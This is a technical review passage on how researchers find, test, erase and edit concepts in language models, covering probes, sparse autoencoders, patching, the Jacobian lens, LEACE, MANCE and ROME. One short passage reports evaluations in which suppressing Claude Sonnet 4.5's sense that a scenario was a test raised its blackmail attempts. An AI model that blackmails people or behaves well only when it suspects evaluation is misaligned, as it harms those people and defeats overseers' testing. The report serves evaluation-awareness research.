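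Learning that two things go together can also change how a learner represents each of them. According to the oldest theory, their representations become more alike because the brain strengthens connections between cells that are active together. Another theory is that the representations move apart, which would keep the memories from being confused. Under the non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis, pairs that start out moderately similar move apart, very different pairs stay as they were, and very similar pairs may merge. In 2022, Wammes and colleagues reported an fMRI experiment in which people repeatedly saw pairs of images. The representations of moderately similar pairs moved apart in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, but not in the rest of the hippocampus.

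Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, adapted this experiment to in-context learning. The prompt repeats two tokens, *x y x y … x*, and the model has to predict *y*. If h(x, r) is the last layer's vector for *x* at the *r*th repetition, the change in similarity is

ΔS = cos(h(x, r), h(y, r)) − cos(h(x, 1), h(y, 1))

A pair that starts with a cosine of 0.70 and ends with 0.55 has a ΔS of −0.15, which means the two members moved apart. The researchers searched each model's vocabulary for 12 pairs at each of 17 levels of starting similarity, from 0.1 to 0.95. They tested six models with 1 billion to 9 billion weights.

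All the models learned to predict *y* with at least 90% accuracy, and their accuracy stabilized after three to eight repetitions. In *Non-Monotonic Plasticity in Large Language Models*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, Kolling and Toneva (2025) report that only pairs with a starting similarity of 0.6 to 0.75 moved significantly apart during this stable period. While accuracy was still rising, pairs that started out more similar tended to move further apart. After many more repetitions, two models began to make mistakes again, and the human-like pattern then disappeared.

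In models, the researchers could also measure how similar *y* is to all the other tokens that might have followed *x*, which can't be measured in a brain. They estimated this from 1,000 random tokens. Pairs moved further apart when more of these tokens were similar to *y*, which fits the idea that the change helps to avoid confusion.

The resemblance to the brain may partly result from measuring the last layer, where the vector mainly determines the next token. After learning, the vector at *x* has to produce *y* and the vector at *y* has to produce *x*. This difference in outputs could push some pairs apart without anything like the process in the hippocampus. The models also saw one pair over and over with nothing in between, so some of the change may come from repetition alone. A control in which the same tokens recur without being paired would show how much comes from learning the association.

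### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's embedding, leaving all the existing weights unchanged. The embedding started as a copy of the embedding of a word with little meaning. Training then made the answers in the training data more probable when a request ended in "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" stands for the new word. In an early, informal experiment, those answers were all a single sentence long.

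Gemma began to answer in one sentence when a request included the new word. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, they thought this was a failure until they tried the word. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." This was closer to the style of the new word than its answer when they asked for a single sentence. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave a short recipe in response to "lack".

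The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that works as a synonym for the model but looks wrong to people. If the effect is general, a model's concept LACK has connections that ours doesn't, and a list of similarity ratings probably wouldn't reveal them. But nobody asked people what "a lack answer" might mean, and some would probably guess that it means an answer that leaves things out.

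The experiment also shows how little a model has to learn to use a new word. One embedding can't add new mechanisms to the model, so Gemma must already have been able to do everything it did with the word. This resembles a person learning the word for a style of writing they can already recognise and produce.

### Which kind of learning looks human?

The evidence for human-like learning is strongest for learning from the prompt. A model learning this way needs few examples, has more trouble with longer rules and, after some training on human answers, makes many of the same mistakes as people at the same points. But the model has every earlier example in its input, whereas a person who has seen 75 shapes has forgotten most of them. Han and McClelland point out that learning from the prompt can't fully explain how people learn, because human working memory is far too small. They suggest that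 it may resemble one part of a larger system, which stores memories elsewhere, retrieves the relevant ones and reasons about them.

Further training looks the least like human learning. Of the two kinds of learning that happen after pretraining, it is the only one that lasts, but the model can end up able to use what it learned in only one direction, and later training can largely erase it. Pretraining is harder to compare with human learning because it produces categories much like ours, but from more text than any person could read.

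The biggest difference may be that people can retain a new concept and still use it flexibly. Someone who works out the chess ranking can reverse it, combine its parts and still remember it next week. The models in these studies could use new information fairly flexibly while it was in the prompt, or keep it in their weights in a more rigid form. A concept is supposed to be both lasting and usable in new situations. The concepts that models acquire in pretraining come much closer to being both, so evidence that a model has a human-like concept of BIRD doesn't show that it could learn a new concept the way a person would.

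## Locating a concept inside a model

If pretraining has given a model a lasting concept of BIRD, its activations should differ consistently when a text is about birds, and the difference should affect what the model writes next. Researchers look for such differences with probes, contrast directions and sparse autoencoders, which read activations without changing them. To test whether a difference affects the output, they have to change the activations, often by activation patching.

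### Reading activations

To train a probe for BIRD, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model, records the vector *h* at one layer for each, and labels the sentence 1 if it is about a bird and 0 if it isn't. A linear probe learns weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the bird sentences and close to 0 for the others. If w = (2, −1) and b = −1, a sentence with h = (2, 1) gets a *p* of 0.88, and one with h = (0, 1) gets 0.12. The researcher ends up with an accuracy on new sentences and a direction, *w*, that separates birds from everything else.

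A probe can also score well by memorising that "robin" and "hen" have the label 1. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe scores 95% on BIRD and 90% on the random labels, it has probably memorised the label of each word. A score of 95% on BIRD and 55% on the random labels would be better evidence that the activations represent birds.

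A contrast direction is simpler to compute. The researcher averages the activations for prompts that involve the concept and subtracts the average for prompts that don't:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

For example, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from Claude, their employer Anthropic's model, just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]." They then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The resulting direction depends heavily on which other concepts are used. If they are all tools, the direction for BIRD will also contain ANIMAL.

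Researchers using probes and contrast directions find only concepts they thought to look for. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the directions that have to change for a model to behave differently, such as refusing a request rather than complying. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that a change in behaviour requires changes to only a few concepts.

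Sparse autoencoders don't need labels either. They rest on the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its vectors have entries, but that only a few are active at once. The autoencoder first computes a long list *f* of feature activities from *h*, then tries to rebuild *h* from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Training minimises

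L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so that most features stay at 0. Suppose h = (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild *h* perfectly from the first two, with activities of 3 and 4, or from the last alone, with an activity of 5. The penalty is 7λ in one case and 5λ in the other, so training favours the single feature. (The directions have a fixed length, since the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by making them longer.)

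Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. A feature that responds to robins, hens and eagles but not to bats is a good candidate for BIRD. The name is a human judgment, and the loss has no term for how the rest of the model uses *h*.

### Testing whether the model uses it

A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. The model's later layers also take these activations as input, but they may not use the direction the probe relies on. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but does not show that the model uses it.

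Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, explain activation patching with a prompt about opposites: hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?. They first run this clean prompt and save the output of one attention head. They then run a corrupted prompt, house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?, in which the pairs no longer have anything in common. Finally, they run the corrupted prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own. The effect of the head is

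effect = P("dirty" | corrupted prompt, head replaced) − P("dirty" | corrupted prompt)

If the probability of "dirty" rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the effect is 0.25, and the head carries something that pushes the model towards the opposite word. In practice, the team used each head's average output over many clean prompts.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a contrast direction to its activations, remove a direction, as in concept erasure, or switch off entire attention heads. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, switched off heads in Llama 3.1 70B and tested it on completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. Switching off 130 heads that attend mainly to repeated items lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. A classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later heads with 100% accuracy,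 so its results alone would not have shown that the model had got worse at the task.

Information can also be present when the model answers wrongly. *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, by Leshinskaya and Webb, summarises a 2025 symposium talk in which Opiełka and Stevenson reported this for relations such as "opposite of". *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) proposes a test: removing the features that only the probe depends on should lower the probe's score without changing the next token, and removing those that only the next token depends on should change the next token but not the probe's score.

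Causal interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine describes models in which several independent groups of components do the same job, and cases where other components took over when researchers switched one off. Removing a component may therefore have no effect even though the model normally uses it. Damage from a removal is not always meaningful either. When Pinier and colleagues switched off 800 randomly chosen heads in Llama 3.1 70B, about 16% of the total, accuracy typically fell from 71.5% to below 50%, so they compared each removal with random removals of the same size.

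### Concepts that don't depend on wording

A concept should be the same whether a text says "bird" or "oiseau". In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to split the model's computation into features, then traced how the features influenced each other. Of the 27 features in the groups that looked multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features and added "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features worked in the same way.

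To swap opposite for synonym, the researchers had to raise the features to six times their normal activity, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. Only 10 of the 27 features were influential enough to appear in the traced circuits for all three languages. The model was also biased towards English, since the shared features for "large" were often more strongly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes conflicting evidence from earlier research, some showing that models share representations across languages and some showing that they process other languages through English. The Haiku results suggest that both can be true of one model.

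In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used patching, which meant taking activations from one translation prompt and inserting them into another. They found that models encode the output language at an earlier layer than the concept to be translated. There would be no reason for this separation if a model simply looked up a French word for an English one.

In the invited talk *Traces of Meaning and Binding in LLMs*, Bau (2026) presents such findings as the start of a path that models follow from tokens to concepts that don't depend on language, then to knowledge associated with those concepts, to functions, and finally to theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else believes. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), his group's work on the early steps, reports that models have two kinds of attention head for copying from earlier text. Token heads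 copy the text exactly, while concept heads copy its meaning and are important for translation. The paper compares this with reading, where people can either sound out a word from its letters or recognise it whole.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) uses the same heads as filters to extract either the meaning or the spelling and grammar from a word's vector. Arithmetic such as "king − man + woman" was much more accurate on the filtered vectors than on the full ones. For capital cities, the meaning filter made it as accurate as the model's own answers when it was given five worked examples. Making a noun plural worked with either filter, but making a verb plural worked only with the spelling and grammar filter, presumably because that change has more to do with grammar than with meaning. Liu and colleagues may have found only a faint parallelogram in models' activations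 for analogies because they used whole vectors, in which meaning is mixed with everything else about a word.

All these methods treat a concept as a fixed direction or region. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, object that context transforms concepts. The concept of a penguin may have a different vector in a story about swimming than in a list of birds, and an average over both may match neither well.

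### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts that a model could put into words if asked. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of a small change. If one number in the activations at some layer rises slightly, the numbers at the last layer shift slightly too, and the Jacobian is the table of all these shifts. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts, and over the current and all later positions in each:

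J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h

scores = W · norm(J h)

Here *W* is the model's table for converting the last layer's vector into a score for every token, and norm is a rescaling step. The input is one activation vector, and the output is a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list contains words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce in general, even if they don't come next in the current text.

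One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping the unstated intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

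The team also tested whether different tasks use the same vector. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such tasks, which also covered animals, months and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. This is some of the best evidence that a model has something like a concept in the psychologist's sense, a single representation that can be used in many thoughts. But the swap failed in nearly half the trials even at double strength, most often with number words.

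Another experiment used passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. When the researchers swapped the model's representation of SPANISH for that of FRENCH, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. A readout alone would not have shown which tasks used this representation of SPANISH. To continue in Spanish, the model must also represent the language in some other way that the swap didn't change. The experiment used only eight passages, but the pattern was nearly the same in all of them.

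The results also give reason for caution about contrast directions, because most of what the averaging method finds for a concept had little to do with the model's ability to name it. The researchers split each concept's contrast direction into a part made of a few lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the direction's variance. In a task where Claude had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, swapping the lens parts of two items put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders at equal strength did so in 5%.

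The link with naming is partly circular, because the lens consists of directions that make words more likely. The swaps that change the model's answer about the number of legs or the capital city are less circular, because the model never had to output "spider" or "China". The lens only covers concepts with a one-token name, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

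Other researchers have extended the lens to open models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) adapts it to concepts with longer names and tests it on five models with 8 billion to 70 billion weights. The better of two versions ranked the target concept in its top ten for 54.5% of 2,400 prompts, and changing the concept's vector altered the answers as predicted. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that in models that process images, activations usually contain more about a concept than its name expresses. For example, a picture of a bicycle on a blank background may also produce activations related to riders and roads. These activations are closer to a concept than a word is, because having the concept BICYCLE includes knowing what bicycles are for.

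### When the stable vector isn't the one that works

Opiełka and colleagues found that a model's most abstract representations may not drive its answers. They studied seven relations, including opposites, synonyms, and cause and effect, in two Llama and two Qwen models. They tested each relation with open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English.

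They used activation patching to find the heads that most increased the probability of the right answer, and added up these heads' outputs to get a function vector. To find heads that represent a relation regardless of format, they used representational similarity analysis. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then compared these similarities with an ideal table that has a 1 if the prompts share a relation and a 0 if they don't. They added up the outputs of the heads that best matched the table to get a concept vector.

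Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Concept vectors were much more alike across formats, though not identical. The two kinds of vector also came from mostly different heads. In each model, the top 20 heads on the two measures had between zero and four in common. An earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), found that patching with a more varied mix of prompts did not help to find heads that represent the relation itself.

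The researchers then added each vector to the activations for ambiguous prompts, which gave examples of opposites followed by examples of English words translated into French. Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B tended to respond to "salty" with the beginning of the French word "salé". The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added a vector for opposites.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
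|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The concept vector has the same effect wherever it comes from. Across the models, however, concept vectors generally had weaker effects than function vectors from the matching format, and they did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They seem to strengthen a relation that the model has already picked up but can't introduce one. Concept heads may detect the relation while function heads apply it, or concept heads may be a backup that the model rarely needs.

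Some difference between formats is expected, because heads that directly promote the answer have to promote a word for an open question and a letter for a multiple-choice question. The near-right angles therefore don't mean that the model has a separate concept of OPPOSITE for each format. They show that the components patching identifies as causes aren't necessarily where the shared concept is clearest. The shared representation also has limits. Opiełka and Stevenson reported in a symposium talk that the heads that carry it don't encode more abstract relations such as "comes after".

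Pinier and colleagues later found that concept heads matter more than patching had suggested. They switched off heads in order of their scores in 17 models and measured the effect on the pattern task. Compared with removing random heads, removing function heads reduced performance by up to 43 percentage points more, and removing concept heads by up to 21 more. Patching tests whether a head can restore the right answer by itself, while removal tests whether the model can still answer correctly without it. A head that works only together with others could therefore fail to restore the answer when patched but still matter when removed.

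They also ranked heads by how closely their outputs resembled human brain activity (EEG) during the same task. Removing the most brain-like heads lowered performance by at most 13 points more than removing random heads, and across all heads, resemblance to brain activity was almost uncorrelated with patching effects (0.017 on average). The brain measure compares only eight patterns, or 28 pairs, so noise could hide a modest relationship. Still, this is direct evidence that a component can match brain recordings even if the model doesn't depend on it much.

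### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers once hoped that finding where a model stores a fact would tell them where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gets right. The study located facts with causal tracing, a form of patching. For example, GPT-J normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% as the city of the Space Needle, but adding random noise to the embeddings for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. Restoring the original activations a few layers at a time then shows which layers bring "Seattle" back.

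They edited the model with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a different answer. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally operates, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

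These correlations are less striking than they look, because edit success varied too little for tracing to explain much. Edits at layer 6 were 99% successful on average, and those at every other layer tested except the last were over 96% successful. Because edits worked at so many layers, a successful edit is poor evidence that a fact was stored at the edited layer, though many researchers had used edits to confirm a fact's location. An edit may instead add a signal strong enough to override whatever the other layers contribute.

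Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit. They designed one to match causal tracing closely by training the model to give the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing results predicted this edit's success to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, locating a concept helped predict where an intervention would work. Swaps succeeded most often with countries, whose lens vectors were strongly present in the activations before the swap, and least often with number words, whose vectors were weakly present. The results may differ because Gurnee and colleagues read and changed the same vectors, while Hase and colleagues located facts in activations and then edited weights. Finding a concept in activations is therefore a reasonable guide to changing how the model processes its current input, but a poor guide to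 where its weights store the concept.

Where BIRD is found in a model can therefore depend on the task, the format of the prompt, and whether researchers want to read the concept or change it. This matters when they use tools such as the lens to check a model's behaviour. In tests where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail someone, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model was using the concept the lens had found, since removing those directions reduced how often Claude described the situation as a test from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

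But a concept's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model lacks the information. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, so it was tracking their length. Yet numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked a question that required the count. Changing those numbers changed Claude's answer, but a similar change had no effect on where it broke the lines.

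## Erasing a concept from a model's activations

Concept erasure tests how a model behaves without a concept, whereas swapping SPANISH for FRENCH inside Claude shows how a model behaves with the wrong one. A researcher edits the activations at some layer so that no classifier of a given kind can recover the concept, changing them as little as possible otherwise, and then runs the remaining layers on the edited activations. If the model's predictions get worse, it was probably using the concept.

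### From repeated projection to LEACE

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). It trains a linear probe for the concept and subtracts from each activation *x* the part that lies along the probe's direction *w*:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

Now w·x′ is 0 for every text, so this probe gives the same answer for all of them. A new probe can usually still find the concept in another direction, so the method removes that direction too. It repeats this until new probes do no better than guessing the most common label. On GloVe embeddings of words that lean male or female, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds.

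Each round of INLP also removes any other information that lies along the probe's direction. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) found that removing a single direction could be enough to erase gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) matched the results of 35 rounds of INLP by removing only one direction, the difference between the two groups' average vectors.

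*LEACE* (2023) explains why the averages are enough. It proves that linear classifiers can't achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. An equivalent condition is

Cov(x, z) = 0

where *z* is the concept label. In other words, no number in the activation tends to be higher for one label than for another. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit that meets this condition with the smallest mean squared change:

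r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* keeps only the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a label with two values, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where *c* is Cov(x, z) and Σ is the table of covariances between the activation's own entries.

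Suppose *z* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, *n* is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the activation is (z + n, n). Only the first coordinate covaries with *z*, so c = (1, 0). The rows of Σ are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and those of its inverse are (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The fraction is therefore (z + n) − n = z. LEACE subtracts (z, 0) and returns (n, n), a mean squared change of 1. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also remove *z*, but the mean squared change would be 2 because this removes the noise from that coordinate too. LEACE can keep the noise because the second coordinate contains a copy of it.

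INLP does worse on this example. A probe can recover *z* perfectly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so w = (1, −1), and the first round returns (n + z/2, n + z/2), which still contains *z*. The next round removes the only remaining direction and returns (0, 0), with a mean squared change of 3.

### What linear erasure misses

Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept label is their product. The label is +1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so the covariance between the activations and the label is already zero, and LEACE returns every activation unchanged. A classifier that multiplies the coordinates can still predict the label perfectly.

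A straight line can classify three of these four points correctly. The proof allows this because it concerns the loss that probes are trained to reduce, not their accuracy. So the claim that "no linear classifier can recover the concept" slightly overstates the guarantee. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about scores that rank one class above another.

After INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a small neural network still recovered gender from the same GloVe vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that a method can hide gender across a whole dataset but leave it detectable within a subgroup, such as nurses.

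*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extended erasure to some nonlinear classifiers, but edits designed to block one type of classifier often failed to block others. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without badly damaging the activations is infeasible in general, since activations could in principle contain a concept in encrypted form. Later methods aim to make the concept hard to recover in practice. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a neural network probe to decide how to change each activation. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a method that reduces the statistical dependence between activations and the concept.

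### Keeping edits close to natural activations

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) assume that natural inputs produce activations in only a small, curved part of the available space, called a manifold. An edit that moves activations out of this region is likely to disturb other information, so their method is designed to move them along the manifold.

For each activation, the method finds its nearest neighbours among the unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary. It then calculates which change to the activation would most affect a neural network probe for the concept, and keeps only the part of that change that lies along those directions. It moves the activation in the resulting direction by at most a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. It repeats this for many rounds and retrains the probe every eighth round, because a new probe may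 still detect the concept when the old one no longer can.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the largest differences between the classes in how their activations vary. This would erase the concept in the product example, where the coordinates have the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other. But because that example has only two coordinates, MANCE++ would have to delete both.

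The researchers tested the method in 119 settings. Thirty-nine involved text, with 13 language models and three concepts: gender, the safety of an answer, and sycophancy. The other 80 involved 40 attributes of faces in photographs, each with two sets of control attributes. In every setting, the researchers used a new nonlinear probe to try to recover the erased concept. They defined leakage as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They also measured how well a probe could still predict a control concept, such as a person's profession when the erased concept was gender. The table shows the text results when control accuracy could fall by at most 3 percentage points, with leakage averaged over the settings that met this limit.

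| Method | Settings within the limit (of 39) | Leakage | Settings with leakage near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 39 | 18.6 points | 5 |
| INLP | 39 | 13.8 points | 7 |
| Obliviator | 39 | 4.0 points | 13 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 30 | 9.8 points | 11 |
| MANCE++ | 37 | 0.0 points | 32 |

Erasure was harder when the target was correlated with the controls. In the face data, for example, being labelled male is correlated with not wearing lipstick. MANCE++ stayed within the 3-point limit for all 40 face attributes with the least correlated controls, but for only 34 with the most correlated ones.

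MANCE++'s advantage over linear methods is large enough to be convincing, though the exact figures overstate it. For methods that work in rounds, the researchers reported whichever round came closest to chance on the test data, while one-step methods like LEACE have only one result to report. The version without the manifold constraint also differed in using the same step size for every activation, so comparing it with MANCE++ doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. The comparison with Obliviator is unclear because, according to another table in the paper, Obliviator stayed within the limit in only 13 of the 39 settings.

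A stronger probe might also find what this one missed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes a nonlinear method that does have guarantees, but only under stated conditions. Avitan and colleagues also tested the edited activations only by training probes on them. They didn't let the language models continue from those activations, so their results show how well we can remove a concept but not whether the models were using it.

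### Erasure as a test of use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to remove grammatical information from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still predict the word at each position. The unedited model was 94% accurate, since its input included the word in this version of the test. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the model back the erased labels and retrained its output layer, to check that the missing labels accounted for the drop in accuracy.

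Erasing detailed parts of speech, which distinguish singular from plural nouns, for example, reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy to 12.3%, while erasing random directions reduced it to 56.5%. Erasing where phrases begin did not reduce it, although a probe could read this from the activations with 85% accuracy (guessing would give 59%). Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of erasure. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the edited layer.

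Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each edit.

| Property | INLP | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
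| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the detailed parts of speech, INLP used 765 projections on vectors of only 768 numbers, which left little information for the model to use. Removing random directions did even more damage for two of the three properties. LEACE removed at most 45 directions and had a larger effect than random removal every time. BERT therefore seems to use parts of speech, but much less than the original experiment suggested. The random control is still lenient, because directions that separate nouns from verbs probably account for more of the variation in the activations than random ones do, so removing them might do more damage whatever they represent.

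*LEACE* extends the test to every layer of several larger models. Erasing parts of speech raised LLaMA 13B's prediction error from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. For Pythia 6.9B, the error rose from 0.64 to 3.57, above the 2.66 from guessing by token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only information about parts of speech should still be able to use those frequencies, so some of the increase probably comes from other damage.

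### Damage beyond the target

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that such damage is hard to avoid. They proved that, under certain conditions, a probe will use features that merely correlate with a concept, even if the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages those other features. This can make a classifier worse even if it never used the concept, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had. In their experiments, INLP did more damage the more closely the concept correlated with the task, until the classifier was only guessing.

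LEACE doesn't depend on a trained probe, but it can't separate concepts that always occur together. If all birds in a dataset have feathers and nothing else does, an edit that removes all covariance with BIRD also removes all covariance with FEATHERS. If performance drops after the edit, we can't tell which of the two the model was using. It's also unclear whether losing FEATHERS should count as collateral damage, since a person's concept of birds gives access to the information that birds have feathers.

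Another problem is that the edited activations may be unlike any the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that several common interventions have this effect. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also trigger computations that the model doesn't normally perform. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that these computations can even produce the output the researcher expected.

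A small edit can still produce an activation that does not occur naturally. In the worked example, the two coordinates of a natural activation always differ by exactly 1, but after LEACE they are equal. Reversing the sign of *z* gives (n − z, n), which occurs naturally, but the mean squared change is 4, compared with 1 for LEACE.

This may help explain a result in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024). The researchers edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, as in "the boy with the keys", where the verb has to agree with "boy". They scored each method on how completely it changed this property and how little it affected BERT's representation of whether the other noun, here "keys", is singular or plural. Methods that switched singular to plural were more reliable at every layer than INLP and a related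 method, which try to remove the property altogether. An English subject is nearly always singular or plural, so activations that indicate neither were rare in BERT's training. No method was reliable at all layers, and the researchers didn't test LEACE.

Most of these experiments erase broad properties such as gender or part of speech, and *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts. A good test for BIRD would be to erase the concept, then check whether the model still predicts that a robin flies and lays eggs, and whether it can still answer similar questions about trout. Even a successful edit would leave the model's weights unchanged.

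## Removing or changing a concept in a model's weights

Removing BIRD from a model permanently requires changing its weights, not just its activations. Researchers developed most methods for doing this to remove copyrighted stories, private information or dangerous knowledge, but the results also show how closely a concept is tied to related ones.

Removing a concept this way can easily ruin the model or leave the knowledge in place. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) therefore set three goals for their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). The edited model should show no trace of the knowledge (innocence), write fluent text when the concept comes up (seamlessness), and keep its other abilities (specificity). Meeting all three together is difficult, since a model that produces only gibberish meets the first goal and an unedited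 model meets the other two. On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues explain that seamlessness means acting as if the model had never heard of the concept. This rules out refusing to answer, since a model has to recognise a question about Harry Potter to refuse it.

### Rewriting one fact at a time

Researchers edited single facts before they tried to remove whole concepts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and his colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats the second half of an MLP as a lookup table. The key *k* is the expanded list of numbers inside the MLP, and multiplying it by the weight matrix *W* gives the value *v* = *Wk*.

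Suppose we want a model to answer that Harry Potter's school is Eton. ROME records the key k\* at the last token of "Harry Potter" and searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Eton". It then changes the weights to

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (uᵀk\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

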